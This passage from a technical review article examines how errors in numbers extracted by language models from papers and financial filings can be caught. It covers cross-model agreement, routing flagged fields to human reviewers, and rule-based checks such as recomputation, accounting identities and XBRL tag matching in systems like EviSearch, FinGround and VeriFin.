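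Both teams evaluated their systems as a whole, so their results do not show how much the checking step contributed. FinAgent-RAG, which searches again when a check fails, gives a rough idea for financial questions. Removing its check lowered accuracy by 1.63 points.

### Two models extracting independently

In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extract 48 fields from eight papers on repeat knee-ligament surgery in children and adolescents. Neither model could see the other's answers. A surgical resident then compared the answers with a key that two medical students had prepared and the resident had checked.

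| Result | Fields | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both models fully correct | 315 | 82.0% |
| One model fully correct | 24 | 6.3% |
| Neither fully correct, at least one partly correct | 30 | 7.8% |
| Both models wrong | 15 | 3.9% |

According to the abstract, 365 fields (95.1%) had at least one fully correct answer, but the detailed counts add up to only 339 (88.3%). GPT-5.2 alone was fully correct in 328 fields (85.4%), so by the detailed counts, even a reviewer who always chose the better answer would have gained only about three percentage points.

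The models' errors overlapped heavily. Both models failed to give a fully correct answer in 45 fields, compared with the eight or nine expected if their errors had been independent. Most of the incomplete answers lacked a detail such as the range of a measurement. Some errors were misattributions, in which a model assigned a surgical technique to the first operation instead of the repeat operation, or the reverse.

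Running both models cost $3.22 in total, and the slower one took 36 minutes. A second extraction is therefore a small expense compared with the time a person needs to resolve the differences.

Gong, Bang and Shin (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, report that when two models agreed on an answer, it was correct 94% of the time. This figure comes from a 2024 test in which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus extracted 23 variables from each of 17 publications on prostate cancer trials. When the models disagreed, each received the other's answer and had to reconsider.

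| | Values | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The models agreed at first | 342 | 94% |
| The models disagreed at first | 49 | GPT-4 Turbo 41%, Claude 50% |
| – agreed after reconsidering | 25 | 76% |
| – still disagreed | 24 | GPT-4 Turbo 18%, Claude 45% |

The 94% accuracy applies only to the 87% of values on which the models agreed at first. Over all 391 values, GPT-4 Turbo was 89% accurate and Claude 90%. The gain therefore came from setting aside the values on which they disagreed, which someone still has to resolve.

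About 20 errors remained among the 342 values on which the two models agreed. Nearly all of them seem to have been omissions, because precision for these values was 100% and recall was 92%. A figure that both models returned was almost always right, but the paper sometimes contained a value for a field that both had left blank.

Letting the models see each other's answers resolved about half of the disagreements, but about a quarter of the resulting answers were wrong. A system that accepts agreed values automatically should therefore keep these values separate from those the models agreed on initially.

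### Why two models agree on a wrong value

If two models each got 90% of values right and made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on only 1% of values, and they would not always give the same wrong answer. At least 98.8% of the values they agreed on would be right.

Suppose instead that each model is still right on 90% of values, but both misread the same 5% in the same way. If their other mistakes are independent and never produce the same wrong value, the models agree on 90.3% of values, and 94.5% of those are right. These figures are close to the 87% agreement and 94% accuracy in the 2024 test, although other patterns of shared errors could produce similar results.

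Two models can make the same error when they receive the same flawed input. If the conversion to text drops the footnote below the Brandt Tools table, both may report 48,620 as revenue from all operations, although it covers only continuing ones. An unclear request can also lead both to the same wrong row. Repeated answers from one model can share an error too. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) found that, on synthetic financial summaries, all the sampled answers had the same meaning in 99% of the cases with a hallucination.

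Agreement is less informative for details that require interpretation. In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) had four models extract 22 details from 91 papers on the use of AI with brain scans. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The researchers sorted the details by difficulty before analysing agreement.

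| Difficulty | Unanimous answers | Exact match with the expert answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 524 | 96.6% |
| Medium | 365 | 73.2% |
| High | 21 | 38.1% |

Part of this decline comes from strict scoring, which counted different phrasing as an error, and many details were words rather than numbers. Of the 910 unanimous answers, 85.8% matched the expert answer exactly and 95.3% matched it in meaning. But scoring by meaning raised the match rate least for the hardest details, so phrasing probably does not explain the whole decline. The models rarely agreed on these details, and 21 answers are too few for a precise rate.

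Disagreement can be a false alarm for the same reason. In 345 cases, all four models gave different answers, but in 96.2% of these, at least one answer had the same meaning as the expert's. A reviewer could often have chosen from the models' answers instead of searching the paper from scratch. Numbers should cause fewer false alarms, because a program can match amounts written in different units.

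### Sending disagreements to a person

EviSearch uses disagreement between agents to decide which fields a person should review. One agent reads the whole paper, including images of the pages, while another sees only the text of pages it finds by searching. A third agent, the verifier, first extracts the values without seeing the others' answers, then compares all three sets and chooses the final values. EviSearch flags a field for review if the first two agents disagree or if the verifier cannot reproduce the value.

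Claude Opus 5 scored the results against answers from clinicians, with partial credit for incomplete answers.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One reading by a single model | 89.01% |
| Agent that reads the whole paper | 89.71% |
| Agent that searches for pages | 92.27% |
| EviSearch without human review | 91.70% |
| EviSearch with random review of 15.6% of fields | 93.00% |
| Search agent with random review of 15.6% of fields | 93.47% |
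| EviSearch with review of the 15.6% it flagged | 95.22% |

Without human review, the full system was slightly less accurate than its own search agent. Comparing the agents helped only when their disagreements determined which fields a person reviewed. Accuracy was then 1.75 points higher than when a person reviewed the same number of randomly chosen fields from the search agent's results.

For a single paper with 133 fields, a reviewer would receive about 21 flagged fields, roughly six of which contain errors. Another eight or so fields with errors would not be flagged. The published totals show where the lost accuracy lies:

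| Fields | Share of all fields | Accuracy before review | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15.6% | 77% | 3.5 |
| Left blank by both extraction agents | 47.8% | 94% | 2.8 |
| Same value from both extraction agents | 36.6% | 95% | 2.0 |

As in the 2024 test, shared blanks hide many errors. Reviewing the blanks as well would raise accuracy to 98.04%, but the reviewer would have to check 63.4% of all fields. A team that cares more about wrong values than missing ones could reasonably skip the blanks.

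No person took part in this comparison, so Ahuja and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would correct every error in the fields selected for review. If the reviewer corrected only half of those errors, accuracy would reach about 93.5%. The comparison also measures effort by the number of fields reviewed, although a field on which the agents disagree may take longer to resolve than a random one. All the agents used the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, and adding a different model might reveal other errors.

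Sanlier and colleagues simulated a review process based on agreement among their four models. The system accepts unanimous answers, a person quickly checks those on which three models agree, and the rest receive a full review. They estimated that this reduces effort by about 59%, assuming that a quick check takes a fifth as much effort as a full review. However, 4.7% of the automatically accepted answers were wrong in meaning.

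A reviewer's correction can also improve later extractions. If an error in EviSearch comes from an unclear definition, the reviewer can change the definition or add a note for the agents. Several rounds of these changes raised the system's accuracy from 89.91% to 91.70% without retraining. One of the researchers acted as the reviewer and did not see the answer key.

Some teams use the model to check or duplicate a person's work instead. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* (2025), GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on 92.4% of the data, and 5.2% of the data it extracted were wrong. For the systematic review *Efficacy and safety of maternal RSV vaccination against infant lower respiratory tract* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 helped check extraction decisions against the source documents, and the human author made all final decisions.

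### Whether reviewers trust cited values too much

A reviewer may check a value less carefully if it comes with a page number and a highlighted passage. Vivekanantha and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestions too readily. Gong and colleagues warn that relying heavily on such tools may weaken researchers' analytical skills. But neither team measured whether a citation makes reviewers more likely to accept a wrong value, so the size of this risk is unknown.

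A citation alone is weak evidence that a value is correct. EviSearch cited a page and a quotation for every value it output, including the wrong ones. The reviewer therefore has to check the column heading, treatment group and time point as well as the digits.

EviSearch highlighted all the relevant numbers for 73% of numeric values and some of them for another 9%. The remaining values were not printed on the cited page, for example because an agent had calculated them or read them from a chart. To check these, the reviewer has to repeat the calculation or read the chart.

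Human review also leaves some errors. Vivekanantha and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gartlehner and colleagues, in which people checked data that Claude models had extracted. The results were 91% accurate, and the method saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The remaining errors could be model mistakes that the reviewers accepted or new ones they introduced.

One possible safeguard is to hide the model's value until the reviewer has read the source and written down an answer, much as EviSearch's verifier does. This would keep the reviewer from simply confirming the model's answer, but it would use up some of the time that automation saves.

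## Checking values by rule against the source

A program can catch most invented numbers by searching the source document for each one. Matching each number to the tags in a company filing also catches many misattributed ones. The stronger checks reject some correct answers and depend on tags or formulas that many documents lack.

A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same inputs, but a model used as a judge may not. The table lists the main kinds of rule from weakest to strongest.

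| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The figure appears in the source | most invented numbers | misattributed numbers, invented ones that match by chance |
| Type, unit and range | text in a number field, impossible values, large slips of scale | any plausible value |
| Totals and accounting identities | one wrong value among several linked ones | values outside the equations, whole columns from the wrong year |
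| Recomputation | wrong arithmetic | correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, errors within the tolerance |
| Match to XBRL facts | wrong period, unit or entity, and some wrong measures | untagged figures, tagging mistakes, misread questions |

### Searching for the figure

Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026), in *Nomad*, describe a system that explores a set of documents and writes reports on what it finds. They score the numbers in those reports with a program that takes each number from a sentence, table row or list item and looks for it in the cited sources. The program first converts numbers to a common format, so that $1.5M matches 1,500,000. The score depends on where it finds the number:

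| Where the program finds the number | Score |
|---|---|
| In a source cited in the same sentence, row or item | 1.0 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section, if the sentence cites nothing | 0.8 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the report, if the sentence cites nothing | 0.7 |
| Only in an earlier section or the system's research log | 0.5 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section, if the sentence cites a different one | 0.4 |
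| In a source cited elsewhere in the report, if the sentence cites a different one | 0.2 |
| Unknown, because the program cannot open the cited source | 0.1 |
| Nowhere | 0 |

The report's numeric groundedness is the average score over all its numbers. Partial credit makes this average somewhat generous, because an invented number that appears in no source or log scores 0 the first time but 0.5 whenever a later section repeats it.

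A high score also doesn't show that the numbers describe the same things in the report as in the source. If a report states that revenue grew by 15% and the cited source mentions 15% growth in users, the number gets full marks. For this reason, Jia and colleagues also have a language model judge whether the sources support each claim. In reports on 50 papers about AI agents, Nomad and OpenAI's o3-deep-research had almost the same numeric groundedness, 65.9 and 64.7 out of 100, but Nomad scored 45.5 for claim support and o3-deep-research scored 82.4. The claim support score also covers claims without numbers, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from misattributed numbers.

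### Types, units and ranges

Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026), in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*, use a search of this kind as a filter and add several other rules. Their system has Claude Sonnet 4 extract measurements from papers on perovskite solar cells, which use a particular class of crystal to absorb light. A program then checks the results:

- **Type:** Each value must fit a fixed form, with a number in every numeric field. If the output does not fit, the program sends the error message back to the model and tries again, up to three times.
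- **Presence:** The program searches the paper for each number and removes any it cannot find. It accepts other formats, such as 0.213 for 21.3% or 548 millivolts for 0.548 volts.
- **Unit:** It converts values to standard units and flags any unit of the wrong kind, such as volts in a field for time.
- **Range:** It excludes cells with a voltage of 1.56 volts or more, or an efficiency of 27.5% or more.

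The retries fix the format of an answer, but a correctly formatted answer can still contain a wrong number. The search accepts an extracted 21.3% as long as "21%" appears anywhere in the paper. The range limits mainly exclude other kinds of device, such as stacked cells, but they would also exclude a record-breaking single cell. A value from a different cell in the same paper can pass all four checks.

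In a company report, a range check could catch an error of scale. Brandt Tools' revenue of $48,620 would look wrong next to $45.1 million the year before. But the same check would accept $45.1 million as the revenue for 2025, because that amount is plausible.

The effect of these rules on accuracy is unknown. Shabih and colleagues report a precision above 90% for the main groups of fields, but they measured it on the model's raw output, before applying the filters.

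### Totals and accounting identities

Many figures in accounts must add up, so a program can catch some misattributed numbers by checking the arithmetic. In the Brandt table, 2025 revenue minus operating costs equals operating income (48,620 − 41,310 = 7,310). If a model gives the 2024 revenue for 2025, the subtraction yields 45,110 − 41,310 = 3,800, which does not match the operating income of 7,310. But if the model takes all three values from the 2024 column, the check misses the error because those values also add up (45,110 − 38,900 = 6,210).

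Panda tested such rules on financial statements in which one figure had been altered. The program checked 15 relationships and caught 52.8% of the errors, with no false alarms on 43 unaltered sets of statements.

| What the altered figure should match | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| The same or a linked figure in another statement | 738 of 738 |
| A total within the statement | 160 of 516 |
| A figure for another year | 73 of 516 |
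| Varied (tests of the size of the error) | 55 of 172 |

With a tolerance of 0.01%, the size of an error hardly affected whether the program caught it. The program caught even small changes to relationships on its list and missed large changes elsewhere. Loosening the tolerance to 5% reduced the share of errors caught to 21.5%.

When Panda doubled the number of rules to 30, the program caught every error but also flagged every unaltered set of statements. Some of the new rules equated a total with only some of its parts. One compared spending on equipment and buildings with the total cash flow from investing, which also includes acquisitions and sales of investments. The original 15 rules raised no false alarms, but this is weak evidence of their reliability because Panda chose rules that held exactly in the unaltered data.

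US filings list, in machine-readable form, which lines should add up to which totals. Martin checked 104,408 of these totals in 2,826 annual reports and found that 87.7% added up exactly. Most of the others included a line with no number for that period, and among totals with a number for every line, 98.7% added up. The Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system accepts reports whose totals do not add up. A strict check could therefore flag about one total in eight even if the model had copied every value correctly.

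*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) likewise says that when figures in an invoice, payslip or loan schedule don't add up, the error may be in the document itself. Before changing a value, a system should compare each figure in the sum with its original table cell. If they all match, the source or the rule is probably wrong.

A system can also check a figure that appears in two tables by extracting it from both and comparing the results. According to *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025), over 20% of the numerical facts in company disclosures appear more than once. Most figures appear only once, so they cannot be checked this way.

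### Recomputing derived figures

Recomputation tests a figure by calculating it again from its inputs. The perovskite system does this with a cell's efficiency:

efficiency (%) = current density × voltage × fill factor / 100

The fill factor is a percentage that describes how close the cell comes to its ideal power output. The formula assumes standard light, with current density in milliamperes per square centimetre. The program discards a record if the reported efficiency differs from the formula's result by more than 0.2 percentage points.

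Suppose a cell has a current density of 24.0, a voltage of 1.10, a fill factor of 80% and a reported efficiency of 21.1%. The formula gives 21.12%, so the record passes. If the model takes a voltage of 1.05 from another cell, the result is 20.16% and the program discards the record. An incorrect voltage of 1.105 would still pass because it gives 21.2%, and so would a record with all four values from the wrong cell.

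People also make the mistake this rule addresses. Experts who labelled papers by hand often disagreed about which values belonged to which cell. In the finished database, 99.6% of the model's records pass the efficiency test, compared with 82.2% of older records entered by people. This difference does not show that the model was more accurate, because the program had already applied the test to the model's records, and some of the human records fail for other reasons, such as containing averages over several cells.

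### How FinGround checks an answer

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, combine recomputation with other checks for answers about company filings. Their system works in five steps:

1. It retrieves passages and tables, keeping the row and column headings with each cell.
2. It splits the model's answer into atomic claims, each of which states a single fact.
3. It sorts the claims into six types and applies a different check to each.
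4. It labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
5. It rewrites the contradicted and unverifiable claims and adds a citation to a passage or table cell.

| Type of claim | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | total revenue of $42.3 billion | match the value, unit, period and entity to a table cell |
| Temporal | a fall in revenue in the third quarter | compare the dates |
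| Entity and attribute | the name of the finance chief | match the person to the role |
| Comparative | revenue growth of 15% | recompute the change |
| Regulatory | a reference to a securities rule | look up the rule |
| Computational | a gross margin of 62.4% | find the formula and recompute the result |

For computational claims, FinGround picks one of 47 formula templates, calculates the result from table cells, and accepts the claim if it is within 0.5% of that result. Language models do much of the rest, including splitting the answer and finding the evidence. The main checker is a small model trained on labels from GPT-4o, so only parts of the system use fixed rules.

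Gross margin shows how the recomputation works. It is the share of revenue left after the cost of goods sold:

gross margin = (revenue − cost of goods sold) / revenue

Suppose a note in the Brandt Tools report gives the cost of goods sold as $20,372 thousand in 2025 and $18,811 thousand in 2024. The margin for 2025 is (48,620 − 20,372) / 48,620, or 58.1%. The margin for 2024 is 58.3%.

| Gross margin claimed for 2025 | Relative difference from the correct result | Verdict |
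|---|---|---|
| 62.4% | 7.4% | rejected |
| 58.3% | 0.3% | accepted |

The system would accept the 2024 margin as the margin for 2025. Rounding to one decimal place changes a percentage by at most 0.05 points, so a tolerance of 0.05 points would reject the figure 58.3%. If the 0.5% tolerance means half a percentage point, the check is even looser.

The recomputation can also reject a correct claim if it uses the wrong inputs. If the system used Brandt's total operating costs instead of the cost of goods sold, it would calculate a margin of 15.0% and reject the correct 58.1%.

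### What FinGround improves

Guo and colleagues tested the system on FinQA, a set of 8,281 calculation questions about company earnings reports. They compared it with GPT-4o reasoning step by step.

| System | Unsupported claims | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its original search | 18.6% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o with FinGround's search | 11.3% | 75.8% |
| FinGround, removing failed claims | 3.6% | 70.2% |
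| FinGround, rewriting failed claims | 3.6% | 75.1% |

Compared with GPT-4o using its original search, the full FinGround system cut the share of unsupported claims by 15 percentage points but raised accuracy by only 1.7 points. When GPT-4o used FinGround's search, it was slightly more accurate than the full system, but more of its claims were unsupported. The better search therefore explains the gain in accuracy, while the checks mainly changed which claims remained in the answers.

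The measure of unsupported claims closely resembles FinGround's own filter. It counts claims labeled contradicted or unverifiable, and FinGround removes or rewrites claims with the same two labels. A system built this way can score well even if it removes some correct claims and keeps some wrong ones.

There is some independent evidence that the filter recognises errors. Three financial experts labelled 200 examples without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the small checking model had an F1 score of 90.8% against their labels. That test measured only error detection. Accuracy on FinQA is a better guide to the quality of FinGround's finished answers, because FinQA's answer key does not depend on the filter.

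FinGround's overall accuracy is also uncertain. The paper reports 71.2%, but the system's results on the three main tests (75.1%, 78.3% and 67.9%) average 73.8%. For every competing system, the reported figure equals the average. If 71.2% is right, FinGround was slightly less accurate overall than GPT-4o with its original search, which scored 71.9%.

Rewriting introduced new errors in 4.1% of a sample of 300 rewritten claims. In one case, FinGround changed the stated improvement in a company's operating margin from 3.2 percentage points to 1.2, but the correct figure was 1.1. The risk grows with the number of rewrites, and 14.3% of answers with three or more rewritten claims contained a new error. FinGround therefore rewrites the whole answer when three or more claims need rewriting. This seemed to help, but the sample was too small to be sure.

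A rewrite can also make a faithful summary unfaithful. When filings disagree because a company has restated a value, FinGround uses the latest figure and flags the conflict. In a summary of Apple's 2021 report, FinGround could replace an original cash flow figure with the restated one from the next year's report.

The checker is weakest on small errors. It caught 90.2% of errors overall, but only 71.4% in a test of 50 claims whose values were within 5% of the truth. It mostly missed percentages off by 0.3 points or less and amounts off by up to 2%. Numerical thresholds raised the share caught to 89%, but also raised the false-alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points.

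FinGround also misses errors when its search does not retrieve the inputs to a calculation. In a four-week trial, 24 analysts found 27 errors that FinGround had missed, and about 15 of them involved such calculations. FinGround costs $0.003 per question to run, compared with $0.047 when GPT-4o does the checking.

### How VeriFin fixes the formula first

A checker that takes its formula from the answer can repeat the answer's mistake. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, avoid this by establishing the formula separately and taking the inputs from XBRL tags:

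1. A model answers the question.
2. A language model works out from the question and retrieved passages which measure, period, unit and inputs the calculation needs.
3. The program looks for an authority for the formula: the question itself, the totals declared in the filing, a list of standard definitions or a definition in the filing's text.
4. It finds a tagged fact for each input with the right concept, period and unit, and uses the filed value even if the model read a different one.
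5. A solver, which is a program that tests whether equations can all hold at once, compares the answer with the result.
6. The system accepts or rejects the answer, or abstains if it cannot establish the formula or an input.

One question is about Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025. The filing lists $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration, which add up to $62,151 million. An answer of $57,467 million, the total for 2024, would fail a check against this sum, although a search for the number in the filing would find it.

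The tolerance is half a unit in the last digit that the filing reports, or $0.5 million here. This is strict enough to reject the 58.3% gross margin in the Brandt example. But it would also reject a correctly rounded answer of $62.2 billion if applied literally, so the tolerance for a summary would need to match the summary's own rounding.

### What VeriFin accepts and rejects

Hall and colleagues compared VeriFin with a language model that judged the same answers. The table shows the results for answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. XBRLFiling is the researchers' own set of questions. They also selected numerical questions from two existing tests, TAT-DQA and FinanceBench.

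| | XBRLFiling | TAT-DQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 600 | 403 | 67 |
| Wrong answers accepted by the judge | 87 | 44 | 23 |
| Wrong answers accepted by VeriFin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answers accepted by the judge | 166 | about 270 | 31 |
| Correct answers accepted by VeriFin | 304 | 196 | 24 |
| Correct answers rejected by VeriFin | 63 | 73 | 8 |
| Abstentions by VeriFin | 2 | 82 | 15 |

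On XBRLFiling, VeriFin accepted 138 more correct answers than the judge and accepted no wrong ones, but it rejected 63 correct answers, or about one in six. On TAT-DQA and FinanceBench, it often abstained and accepted fewer correct answers than the judge. The judge's correct acceptances on those two tests are derived from its published precision.

The judge was also a weak baseline on XBRLFiling. Another checker, FinDVer, has a language model reason over retrieved passages before it decides. Based on its published precision, FinDVer accepted about 260 correct answers and 34 wrong ones. VeriFin did better than FinDVer too, but by a smaller margin than over the judge.

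VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong from any of the six models on any of the three tests. This is strong evidence that it can block the kinds of errors in those tests. But Hall and colleagues built the XBRLFiling questions from the totals that companies declare in their filings, and VeriFin uses the same totals as a source of formulas. If a company's tags are wrong, the same mistake can appear in both the answer key and the checker. VeriFin's list of definitions also includes 19 entries written specifically for FinanceBench.

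With a better answering model, most rejections can be false alarms. The published results imply that GPT-5.5 gave only three wrong answers to the 600 XBRLFiling questions. VeriFin rejected all three, along with 37 correct ones. A team that dropped every rejected answer would lose about 12 correct values for each error it avoided, so it would be better to have a person check them.

Many of these false alarms arise before the solver does any arithmetic. In one case, VeriFin compared a correct answer for fiscal 2025 with figures for fiscal 2026. In another, it treated the value of property after depreciation as the value before depreciation. Differences in sign caused further mistakes.

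VeriFin could also accept a wrong answer if its language model misread the question. If the model chose the tag for long-term debt when the question covered all debt, as two models in NumTrace did for ExxonMobil, the check would confirm the incomplete figure. XBRLFiling hardly tests this risk, because its questions cover only 15 common measures, such as net income.

A rejection can still help the model correct its answer, because VeriFin reports which input, formula or result conflicts with the filing. On XBRLFiling, Qwen3-30B corrected 46.3% of its rejected wrong answers after one attempt with this information, compared with 6.5% after a general request to try again. The two percentages come from different sets of answers, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

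### When tags are missing, wrong or ambiguous

XBRL checks work only on tagged figures. Companies tag their financial statements, so a program cannot check a figure that appears only elsewhere, such as in management's discussion of the year. Hall and colleagues included a TAT-DQA question only if they could find a matching filing with XBRL data, but VeriFin with Qwen3-30B still abstained on about a fifth of the questions.

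Tags can also be wrong. Palantir attached three years of numbers to the wrong lines, and checking values against those tags would not have caught the errors. XBRL US, which promotes the format in the United States, publishes rules for finding such problems, including costs with a negative sign and parts that do not add up to their total. A program can run these rules on a filing before it relies on the tags.

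Even correct tags can be ambiguous. Martin shows that a figure for one product or business segment can have the same tag as the total, with an extra label identifying the part. Tesla's 2020 automotive leasing revenue of $1,052 million has a general revenue tag and a leasing label, so a program that ignored the label could accept the figure as revenue for the whole company. Companies also change the tags they use over time, as Netflix did for its deferred revenue.

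*How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) measured how well a program can choose between tagged facts. The program recreated three of the XBRL US rules for a competition with 680 test cases. For each case, it had to find the value a company had reported and calculate the value that the filing's other figures implied. It used no language model, processed all the cases in 1.4 seconds and got 95.29% right. The best competition entries got 97.79%.

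The remaining errors were concentrated in cases where several tagged facts fitted the question equally well. No entry got more than 91.98% right on the rule about negative values, where the only calculation is to reverse the sign. The competition classed 12 errors by one of the two winning entries as calculation errors, and at least 11 of them were on this rule. Beskorovainyi concludes that these entries had chosen a wrong fact or method, since the rule involves almost no arithmetic.

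Scientific papers have no equivalent of XBRL. The perovskite system can instead use a standard physics formula that links four values commonly reported in its field. The relationships between values in trial papers are weaker, but a program can still check that a percentage matches the number of patients, or that a standard error is consistent with the standard deviation.

These checks test whether figures agree with each other, but they cannot show which time point or patient group a figure describes. In the SELECT2 trial, for example, recomputation would confirm both the in-hospital death rate and the death rate by day 90, so a program still has to read the paper's labels to tell them apart.
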